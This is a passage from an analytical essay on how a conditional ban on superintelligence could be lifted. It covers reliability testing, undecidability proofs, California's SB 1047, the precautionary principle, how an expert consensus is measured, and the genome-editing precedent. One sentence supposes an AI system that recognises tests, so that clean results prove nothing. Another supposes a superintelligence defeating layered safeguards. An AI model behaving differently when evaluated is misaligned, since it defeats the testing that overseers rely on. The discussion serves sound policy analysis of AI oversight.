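Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and more if the system fails even once.

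| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | Time for 1,000 copies, at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

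Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for as long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing. Someone who can run only 1,000 hours of tests, and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, must already more or less believe that the program is reliable. If a regulator demands this sort of evidence about AI, a feasible trial will hardly change the minds of optimists or pessimists.

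Aviation regulators approved the software anyway. The standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote gave guidance on good practice instead of a numerical limit on software errors, because available methods could not verify such a limit with enough confidence. They thought this meant requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method" of certification. Looking back on the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest more candid options. A regulator could allow a system despite having only limited confidence that it met the requirement, refuse to allow it, or set a less strict requirement at first and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

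The demands that count as impossible can change. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They called this "an impossible proposition" if developers had to do it before the public could use the cars.

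*Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 220 million miles and were adding over 4 million a week. At that rate they would have passed 275 million around July. The benchmark also requires that no one die over that distance, so mileage alone doesn't meet it, but the demand no longer looks absurd. Waymo could build up so many miles because it was allowed to run a taxi service first, and regulators might still be waiting for the full record if they had required it beforehand.

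The number of trials may be less of an obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft, because developers can run millions of short tests cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the testing software could be trusted. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. If a system can recognise tests, neither assumption holds, and even 300 million clean results may show only that the system recognised the tests.

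Nobody can run repeated trials of extinction either, so a limit like Russell's can't rest on counting failures. A developer might instead combine several safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further protection had to come from a separate system. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million, and about 30,000 trials of each without a failure would support the individual figures. Showing that the safeguards were independent would be harder, since a superintelligence able to defeat one might well defeat the other.

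### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some computer scientists argue that the demand for proof of safety is mathematically impossible to meet. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

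Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use a result of Turing's to show that no checker can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. For any harmless, isolated program, one could write a second program that runs the first and does something harmful if the first ever stops. The second program would hurt people only if the first stopped, so a checker that could predict harm could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

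This proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. Anyone can verify that a program that prints "hello" and stops harms nobody. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe and that it is "in every sense fully controllable". Similarly, no procedure can settle every statement of arithmetic, yet mathematicians prove new theorems all the time.

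A regulator can avoid the problem by using a checker that can answer "don't know". The checker would approve a program only if it had a proof of safety, and would reject all others, including some safe ones. Developers would then have to find designs they could prove safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building AI this way, starting with components already proved to be aligned and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment. Their simplest design adds a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless dummy.

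This works only if the filter can recognise an unacceptable output, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining one is the main practical difficulty. For a system that always stops, engineers could in principle check every possible input instead, but a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification, arguing that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world and use a programming language that can express any computation. This is a good reason to expect a proof to be extremely hard, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. Programmers write most ordinary software in such languages and have proved properties of some of it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the use of Rice's theorem. He argues that the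 theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding this isn't necessarily impossible.

A newer argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system will still be safe after its next modification. Because the proof covers only the general case, a developer could still design a system that accepts only changes with a proof of safety, or a law could require new approval after every change. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, though a legislature might gladly accept them.

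The theorems are a good argument against letting companies build whatever they like and expecting a regulator to tell afterwards which systems are safe. They don't show that every safe superintelligence would fail a demand for proof.

### What a proof of software covers

For ordinary software, proof is possible but has usually taken a great deal of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying the core of one operating system, seL4. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs too, which should reduce the work. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini hoped that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they thought no such problems existed yet. In 2011 they wrote that the tools had improved, but that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

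A proof covers a specific claim. It might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which includes far more inputs than anyone could test one by one. It would not rule out crashes on longer inputs or other kinds of failure, such as wrong answers.

Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and cannot show that the description matches the real world. Proof could still be useful under a ban. For example, a developer could meet a strict requirement to prove that the software confining an experimental system has no memory errors for it to exploit, because programmers can define a memory error exactly. Nobody has an exact definition of disempowering humanity, and a criterion that required proof that a superintelligence was safe overall could not be met until someone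 defined safety formally.

### A bill that changed its standard

California's legislature dealt with this problem in SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In the first version, a developer could avoid most of the duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that other people might make to the model, and it had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

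Critics objected that no developer could honestly certify this, because a general-purpose model has countless uses and anyone can retrain it once it is published. The objection was strong for a new model more capable than any before it, but weaker for other models, because a developer could also qualify by showing that its model was less capable than one that had already qualified. A developer that could not certify its model could still train it with safeguards such as a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. So the bill did not ban models that missed the nearly unmeetable standard, but it made them more expensive to develop.

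By the summer, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, legislators replaced that with a duty to take "reasonable care", which courts had long applied in negligence cases, and removed the threat of perjury. Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, so a careful developer could meet it and still produce a dangerous model. Six months earlier, the bill had set a standard that almost no advanced model could meet. The amended bill still forbade the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

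The "reasonable care" standard suits harms that a court can deal with afterwards. Ball conceded in the debate that liability does not help if everyone is dead. For superintelligence, a legislature would probably want a standard between those in the first and last versions of SB 1047, one that requires evidence about the system itself but not proof that harm is impossible.

### When nobody can get the evidence

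Supporters of a strict ban can accept much of this and still reply that the technology is the problem. If a mistake would be irreversible and nobody can get good evidence that the system is safe, then refusing permission is the right decision. Tegmark argued that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars but stops working when one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs. A company that wanted to sell hydrogen bombs couldn't complain that the law required safety evidence it had no way to get.

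This is a strong argument for refusing permission, but it doesn't justify telling developers that evidence could change the decision when it couldn't. It also assumes that refusing is the safer course, and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein would want supporters to show that it is.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle, which put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a possibly dangerous activity. He argues that every option carries risks, so the principle forbids them all, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a drug until its maker proves it harmless protects patients from side effects but leaves them with the disease. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. With superintelligence, they might overlook what Ball fears most, a tyranny in which a few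 people control the technology and most have little power. Ball thinks licensing could make that outcome more likely. If supporters of a ban had to prove that it carried no such risk, they couldn't do so either.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He wants regulators to decide how serious a possible harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, before they take precautions, and then to apply the same standard to the precautions themselves. If any conceivable catastrophe is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both superintelligence and the ban on it. If regulators also require a scientifically plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen, the principle may forbid only one of them. People would then have to compare the evidence that AI would escape control with the evidence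 that a ban would lead to tyranny.

Sunstein would not necessarily oppose a ban, because he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators consider the costs. Steel also asks regulators to choose the least costly precaution that would work. If a ban that allows licensed research would prevent the catastrophe just as well as a total ban would, his version of the precautionary principle favours the ban that allows research.

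Honest supporters of a permanent ban tell legislators that no evidence would be enough to lift it, and they defend that position. A conditional ban implies that developers can get it lifted by meeting the condition, and they may spend years trying. One way to test whether the condition is genuine is to imagine that an honest and competent company has built a superintelligence that really is safe, and ask what the company could submit to the regulator. The condition is genuine if the drafters can describe a submission they would accept and the ban leaves a lawful way to prepare it. The condition may still be out of reach for many years, as 275 million driverless miles were in 2016.

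If the drafters would reject every possible submission, they have written a permanent ban, and legislators who voted for it as a compromise would have been misled.

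## What "consensus" can mean and how the count can be arranged

The Future of Life Institute's condition depends on what scientists think, so a developer could satisfy every regulator that its superintelligence was safe and still not meet it. Whoever designs the count of scientists' views can heavily influence the result.

A claim of consensus has six parts, and it is incomplete until somebody has specified all of them.

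| Part | A choice that makes consensus easier to find | A choice that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | A safe design is possible | Every developer will build safely |
| People counted | Staff of AI companies | Specialists in AI safety |
| Share required | A simple majority | Unanimity |
| Method of counting | A panel that revises the statement until its members agree | One vote on fixed, strongly worded text |
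| "Don't know" | Leave it out | Treat it as "no" |
| Duration | A single poll | The same result every year for ten years |

### "Can be done" and "will be done"

Superintelligence *can* be done safely if at least one workable method exists, even if nobody uses it. The FLI's signatories ask for consensus that it *will* be done safely, which also requires predicting how the builders will behave.

Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a safe method exists, and thinks that each of ten developers has an independent 95% chance of following it. The chance that all ten follow it is about 60%, so the chance that superintelligence will be done safely is about 57%. This expert could sincerely agree that superintelligence "can" be done safely but decline to agree that it "will" be.

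The choice of verb also affects who counts as an expert. Computer scientists are the obvious people to ask about a method, but they have no special knowledge of whether a company will skip a step when a rival is ahead. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have probably studied that more.

The institute's announcement words the safety condition in more than one way. The poll that Hardin describes there was about waiting for scientific agreement that superintelligence "is safe and controllable", which sounds like a property of a finished system. Yoshua Bengio says scientists must determine "how to design" AI systems that are incapable of harming people, which is about what is possible. Probably nobody meant anything by the variation, but a minister who wanted to end the ban could survey scientists on whether a safe design is possible and announce that the condition had been met. Someone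 who wanted to keep the ban could insist on the literal "will", knowing that no honest scientist can vouch for the conduct of every laboratory in the world.

Scientists could more easily judge whether a developer that followed a stated set of rules would keep the risk below a stated limit. The government would then be responsible for enforcing the rules.

### One thousand experts

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI experts. Of these, 500 work at AI companies, and 80% of them say superintelligence can be done safely. Another 300 are machine-learning academics, who are evenly split. The remaining 200 specialise in AI safety, and 20% of them say it can.

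| Who counts | Experts | Number who say "safe" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff only | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Everyone except safety specialists | 800 | 550 | 69% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |
| Everyone outside the companies | 500 | 190 | 38% |
| Safety specialists only | 200 | 40 | 20% |

No one's opinion changes from row to row. A panel of Indian doctors drew up advice on treating leukaemia, described in *Management of B-cell lineage acute lymphoblastic leukemia*. The panel defined a high level of consensus as at least 80% agreeing or at least 80% disagreeing, a moderate level as 60% to 79%, and anything lower as no consensus. By those cut-offs, the company staff have a high level of consensus that superintelligence can be done safely, while the whole group falls just short of a moderate level. If every safety specialist who didn't say "safe" actively disagrees, the specialists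 have a high level of consensus that it can't be done safely.

Each side can give a respectable reason for the row it prefers. Supporters of development can say that company staff know the most advanced systems best, and that people who already feared AI were more likely to become safety specialists. Opponents can say that safety specialists are the only ones who study the question full-time, and that company staff may have a financial stake in the answer.

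Either side could also shift the result without changing the rules. If the companies recruited another 500 experts from abroad with the same opinions as their existing staff, overall agreement would rise to 66%. If charities instead paid to train 400 more safety specialists who shared the views of the current ones, it would fall to 48%.

### Vetoes and abstentions

The word "broad" in the FLI's statement rules out very little. *Human Genome Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the "broad societal consensus" that some people demanded on heritable genome editing means neither unanimity nor majority rule, which still leaves a wide range of possible meanings.

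The philosopher Aviezer Tucker requires unanimity for consensus, at least within a community of experts. Another philosopher, Boaz Miller, objects in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet nearly everyone would say there is a scientific consensus that it does. He imagines 100 people who are each 95% likely to believe something. The chance that all of them do is under 1%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

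A unanimity rule is even harder to satisfy with 1,000 experts. If each one had a 99.9% chance of recognising a safe system as safe, all 1,000 would do so only 37% of the time. The rule would also give every expert a veto, whether the expert was right, mistaken, contrarian or paid by a foreign government that wanted the ban to continue. But unanimity can be easy to obtain if a minister picks the experts, because nine carefully chosen people may well all agree.

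A threshold below 100% gives the veto to groups instead of individuals. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes 95% for a different purpose. He argues that a scientific claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a "scientific fact", and that no claim that met this test has ever been overturned. If a legislature used his figure, any 51 of the 1,000 experts could keep the ban in force, and the 160 safety specialists who don't say "safe" are more than three times that number.

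How the regulator counts abstentions matters almost as much. Suppose 200 of the 410 experts who didn't say "safe" had answered "don't know". Agreement is 59% if the regulator treats those answers as "no", and 74% if it leaves them out. Leaving them out makes sense if those experts know little about the subject. But when a specialist who has studied the evidence doesn't know whether a system is safe, that suggests the evidence isn't good enough yet. Counting such an answer as "no" puts the burden of proof on the developer.

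A legislature might also require the agreement to last, to guard against a passing fashion. But if support were well above the threshold and each annual poll had an independent 20% chance of falling below it by accident, ten polls in a row would succeed only about 11% of the time. Lasting agreement can also be wrong. Miller's example is the belief, dominant in medicine for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. The main cause turned out to be bacteria, and Barry Marshall, one of the scientists who thought so, had to infect himself to be taken seriously.

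### Wording and timing

Vickers has since led a project to ask scientists directly. According to Coda Story, it began with a trial question about the colour of grass, and the results were almost worthless. Some colleagues thought that colour was a property of grass, while others replied that only light of certain wavelengths exists.

In a much larger survey, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Of these, 6,807 answered (33.9%), a high response rate for this kind of survey. Agreement was 95.2% after 4,505 answers, but people who replied later agreed less often, and the final figure was 93.2%. If a ban had depended on a 95% threshold, closing the poll at 4,505 answers would have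 changed the result.

It is odd that such a well-established claim fell short of 95%. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some scientists think nothing is ever beyond reasonable doubt, some enjoy being contrary, and some choose the neutral answer to avoid giving an opinion. One participant said that a virus triggered COVID but that lifestyle and other illnesses helped cause it. Vickers's book implies that claims above 95% are secure, not that claims below it are doubtful. A statute that adopted the figure would make 95% a requirement, which even this claim failed to meet.

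Only 78% agreed at CONICET, Argentina's main public research body. The team asked again with a Spanish sentence that meant "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus", and 142 of 143 scientists agreed. The second group may not have been the same people, and only a quarter of those invited replied. Still, a gap of 21 percentage points on an undisputed fact should worry anyone who plans to ask whether superintelligence is "safe". The researchers suspect that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" read awkwardly in Argentina, and that an invitation from a philosopher made scientists think they were answering a philosophical question.

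Vickers and colleagues conclude that no single percentage is the correct measure of agreement. They recommend repeating the same method for different claims and comparing each result with a baseline. By that standard, about 93% agreement would count as a solid consensus on another claim that included the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". They also describe how someone could get a very high figure for climate change by asking only people who wrote the UN climate panel's reports and leaving out that phrase.

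The project is now a network called C-SCOPE, and more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027. It could presumably poll scientists about superintelligence within weeks. The COVID survey left out scientists in industry because they are harder to identify and rarely have public email addresses. Excluding them for the same practical reasons would remove all 500 company experts from the invented example and cut agreement from 59% to 38%.

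Other methods have their own biases. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes looked for consensus on climate change by classifying the abstracts of published papers, and found none that rejected human-caused warming. Her method works less well when the exact claim is too new to appear in the literature. The leukaemia panel voted in three rounds, discussing and revising statements that had little agreement. This is a sensible way to write medical advice, but a panel on superintelligence that revised its statements this way could reach consensus on one much weaker than the one in the law.

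### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts that a system is safe is useful to a regulator only if they are more likely to agree when the system is safe than when it isn't. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes essentially this point about any two people who share an opinion. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds no evidence. Similarly, if 400 company experts call a system safe because they have all read the same internal report, their agreement may provide little more evidence than the report itself.

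Miller thinks Goldman asks for too much independence, because large groups can divide up the work and correct one another. He argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, which is the case when three conditions are all met. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic concepts. Their conclusion must rest on several kinds of evidence that seem to agree. And the people who accept it must be socially diverse, so that a shared interest or prejudice doesn't explain their agreement.

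A consensus on superintelligence could fail all three conditions. Two experts who both say "safe" don't share a concept if they would accept very different risks. The evidence would be too uniform if it all came from watching how models behave in tests. Miller illustrates the need for social diversity by imagining a consensus that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer. In his example, studies of cells, animals and people all support this conclusion, but tobacco companies paid for every study. For AI, diversity would mean agreement among company staff, publicly funded researchers and scientists in rival countries.

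Experts can also hide their disagreements. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The philosopher John Beatty, whose account Miller retells, found that the report concealed major disputes among geneticists about how much radiation was safe. The geneticists feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject if geneticists seemed divided, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. AI researchers who worried about losing influence over a ban would have a similar reason to hide their disagreements.

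Oreskes puts more weight on the quality of the theory than on the number of people who accept it. She trusts the consensus on climate change because the theory has made successful predictions, survived attempts to refute it and explained many kinds of evidence, among other virtues. Miller points out in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that if those virtues are what make a theory credible, it would be just as credible with only a minority behind it, so the consensus adds no credibility. Oreskes's standard would also be hard to meet for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

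Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, doubts that scientists should aim for consensus. She thinks they often agree because ambition, ideology and respect for famous colleagues happen to lead them to the same view, and that universal agreement is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success. She is just as sceptical about the conferences at which the US National Institutes of Health used to produce consensus statements on medicine, because a statement was premature if the evidence was insufficient and unnecessary if it was already clear.

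Her objection is weaker when applied to a ban. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that consensus meetings can answer questions on the border between science and policy that never come up in ordinary research, and can explain the reasoning. Whether superintelligence is safe enough to permit is one of those questions. Most legislators also can't judge the evidence themselves, however clear it is to specialists.

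Beatty and Alfred Moore propose a different kind of agreement, which they call deliberative acceptance. The whole community agrees that it has discussed a theory properly and that the theory can stand as the group's position, even though some members still think it is false. The discussion must include people who actually hold the dissenting view. Some of the 410 experts who don't say "safe" might accept that their colleagues had heard and answered their objections. This could partly avoid the veto that unanimity creates, though a determined dissenter could still refuse to admit that the discussion was adequate. Miller thinks it remains to be seen whether the proposal is realistic.

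### Who may disagree

One response to obstructive dissenters is to leave them out of the count. Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that politically motivated outsiders had manufactured much of the controversy over climate science. Supporters of AI development might make the same charge against some of its critics, and the critics might make it against the companies.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann ask who should judge whether a dissenter's concerns are genuine, and when a community may stop answering them. According to Miller's summary, they also think that demanding a united scientific front before the government acts may silence legitimate dissent and set too high a bar for action. A ban that ends only on consensus creates both problems, because it gives supporters of development a reason to dismiss their critics as cranks and gives the critics a reason to keep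 objecting indefinitely.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner offer a more definite rule, which relies on inductive risk. They consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful to science if four conditions hold:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks established standards;
- it protects producers from risk at the public's expense;
- the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

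If the hypothesis is that superintelligence would be dangerous, a company scientist who denies it on the basis of careless research could meet all four. A pessimist who denies that superintelligence is safe would rarely meet the third, because they aren't protecting a producer. The rule therefore makes it easier to exclude optimists than pessimists. That is defensible if a catastrophe would be much worse than a delay, but optimists could fairly complain that the rule assumes this. In practice it might exclude hardly anyone yet, because AI safety has few established research standards to break, at least for systems that don't exist.

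Counting dissenters without counting everyone else is also misleading. Vickers and colleagues mention a list of more than 1,000 scientists who doubt the theory of evolution. If "scientist" includes surgeons and civil engineers, there are at least 10 million in the world, and 1,000 dissenters could still leave 99.99% in agreement. Similarly, the tens of thousands of signatures on the FLI's statement can't show what share of AI researchers agree with it.

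### What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about risk, not about whether superintelligence will be done safely. For the best-known one, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. Its *FAQ* says that 2,778 responded, or 15%. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the group paid participants so that the unconcerned would answer too. It asked each participant one of three similar questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median probability was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little about the subject, so activists probably didn't produce that figure.

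O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, based on a mid-2024 survey. They asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk, and the most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. They also found that 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

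The results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives as much as 12%, which would put the combined category ahead of malicious use. The true total may be lower because one answer could belong to several categories.

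O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 ended up in the analysis. The higher rate matches the number who started, and the lower one matches the number analysed. Either way, more than nine in ten didn't take part, and nobody knows whether their views differ from those of the people who did.

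This survey also shows the problem with abstentions. Asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose "neither". Excluding the last group raises agreement to 68%. The survey didn't define the term, so some of those who agreed may have meant different things by it. Researchers at companies were also more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI.

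Recruitment can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to an audience at Harvard. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such events aren't typical, but the audience also answered more than two years later, and the wording was slightly different. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mainly invited authors at one large conference, but also about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from a safety fellowship. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited replied, so a few dozen keen replies from one of those groups could have moved the result.

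The most recent results come from a panel questioned in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely the panel's experts think it is that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The second scenario is much closer to superintelligence, so an opponent of development would have good reason to prefer its figure. But that scenario doesn't assume that developers have met any condition for lifting a ban, and the risk might be lower if they had.

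The panel also considered smaller disasters, defined as events in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median member of the public 35%. On this question, a government could get a more reassuring number by polling the public instead of experts.

None of these medians shows how many experts would call superintelligence safe. An expert who expects a 5% chance of catastrophe could call superintelligence safe under Bostrom's limit of 97%, but not under a limit of 0.1%. Two surveyors using different limits could therefore report opposite majorities from the same 1,000 experts' forecasts.

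## Heritable genome editing: a consensus condition that was replaced

The Future of Life Institute's two conditions, on safety and public support, have a close precedent in genetics. Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that any resulting child can pass the change on. By contrast, editing a patient's blood or liver cells affects only that patient. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made both kinds of editing much easier, and in 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

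That December the US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held an international summit in Washington. Its twelve organisers closed with a statement, which the National Academies published as *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They called any clinical use of germline editing irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

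The organisers thought no proposed use met these conditions yet, because researchers had not explored safety well enough, few cases offered a compelling benefit, and many countries banned the practice. Of these reasons, only the bans reflect much of what society thinks, so the organisers seem to have used the law as rough evidence about consensus. They didn't explain what evidence would show that a consensus had formed.

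### Two texts, fourteen months apart

In February 2017 a committee of the two American academies published *Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics, and Governance*. The committee agreed that nobody should try heritable editing yet, but concluded that trials could eventually go ahead if they met ten criteria. The academies only advise, and American law stopped the FDA from reviewing such a trial.

| | Organisers' statement, 2015 | Committee's report, 2017 |
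|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clinical use is irresponsible "unless and until" both conditions hold | Trials "should be permitted only within" a framework with ten criteria |
| Safety | The relevant issues "have been resolved" | "Credible" data beforehand, rigorous oversight during trials, follow-up over generations |
| Alternatives | Weighed along with risks and benefits | No "reasonable alternatives" |
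| Purpose | Any that meets both conditions | Preventing a serious disease or condition |
| Genetic changes | No specific limit | Converting disease-causing genes to common versions associated with ordinary health |
| Society | "Broad societal consensus" on the proposed application | "Broad ongoing participation and input by the public" |

The committee did not keep the consensus condition. It wanted public participation before anyone considered a trial, and more afterwards, but participation doesn't give the public a veto. If 70% of people opposed a trial, a regulator could listen to them and still approve it, which would have been irresponsible under the 2015 wording.

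The committee replaced the 2015 safety condition with a checklist that was easier to meet in one respect. The 2015 organisers counted research on patients as "clinical use", so scientists had to resolve the safety issues before the first trial. The committee asked for credible data before a trial and careful monitoring once it began, as in drug trials, and so didn't demand evidence that only a trial can supply. In other respects the committee was stricter. The 2015 statement would have allowed genome editing to make children taller if society agreed to it and the method was safe, whereas the committee ruled out every purpose except preventing serious disease.

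Most of the committee's members had not signed the 2015 statement, so they were not reversing a position of their own, although the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge worked on both texts. The American academies sponsored both documents. They were two of the summit's four hosts, and the other two did not help set up the committee.

### The charge of sleight of hand

Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who was one of the twelve organisers in 2015, objected within days. In *Human germline genome editing*, she wrote that the committee had "jettisoned" consensus "with nary a word". She was right about the lack of comment, at least in the committee's closing chapter, which lists every recommendation but never mentions the earlier condition.

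Baylis also accused the academies of "legerdemain", saying they had redirected the public from whether to edit the germline at all to whether to allow enhancement as well as therapy. This is partly unfair, because the committee asked for public input before any heritable trial, including one against disease. But it had already given its own answer on whether such trials could be acceptable, so the public would mostly be discussing the terms for allowing them.

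Baylis returned to the subject that May in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017). She suggested that scientific prestige and a lucrative market were likely motives, but gave no evidence about any particular committee member. She also suggested a more mundane explanation, that the committee found the search for consensus too daunting and set it aside.

The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns against germline modification, thought even the remaining criteria were loose. In *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, Lowthorp and Darnovsky (2017) concentrated on the first, the absence of reasonable alternatives. Nearly all couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by creating several embryos, testing them and implanting a healthy one. At the report's launch, Lowthorp asked whether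 a couple with moral objections to embryo testing would count as having no reasonable alternative, and Lovell-Badge said they would.

One member's answer at a public event doesn't bind the committee, but it fits the committee's own statement that editing might be the most acceptable option for some families because testing involves discarding embryos. On that reading, a criterion that seems to cover only a few couples could cover anyone who objects to discarding embryos. Lowthorp and Marcy Darnovsky add that editing might well destroy just as many embryos as testing.

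### Whether society could ever have agreed

The committee mainly argued that caution need not mean prohibition. Editing might be the only way for some parents to have a genetically related child without a serious disease. The committee also expected disagreement, given "the pluralism of values in society". It conceded that terms such as "serious disease" were "necessarily vague" and that societies would interpret them differently. It acknowledged that opponents might find the criteria strict enough to prevent every trial, and wrote that heritable editing would not be permissible if nobody could satisfy them.

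SP Foundation's *For rules on creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from edited embryos* (2019) reports another reason for the committee's caution about bans. Sharon Terry, a patient advocate on the committee, later said it had avoided endorsing a moratorium because moratoriums tend to get stuck, and it feared putting editing "off limits forever". She was talking about a moratorium, not the consensus condition, but a condition that nobody could meet would have had the same effect.

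Alta Charo, a law professor who co-chaired the committee, accused critics of having "weaponized" the language of consensus without describing what a consensus would look like. She called a global consensus "simply impossible", whether by poll or by vote. The bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman agreed that it was out of reach. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, she pointed out that some people give embryos the moral status of persons and will never accept a procedure that discards unimplanted embryos.

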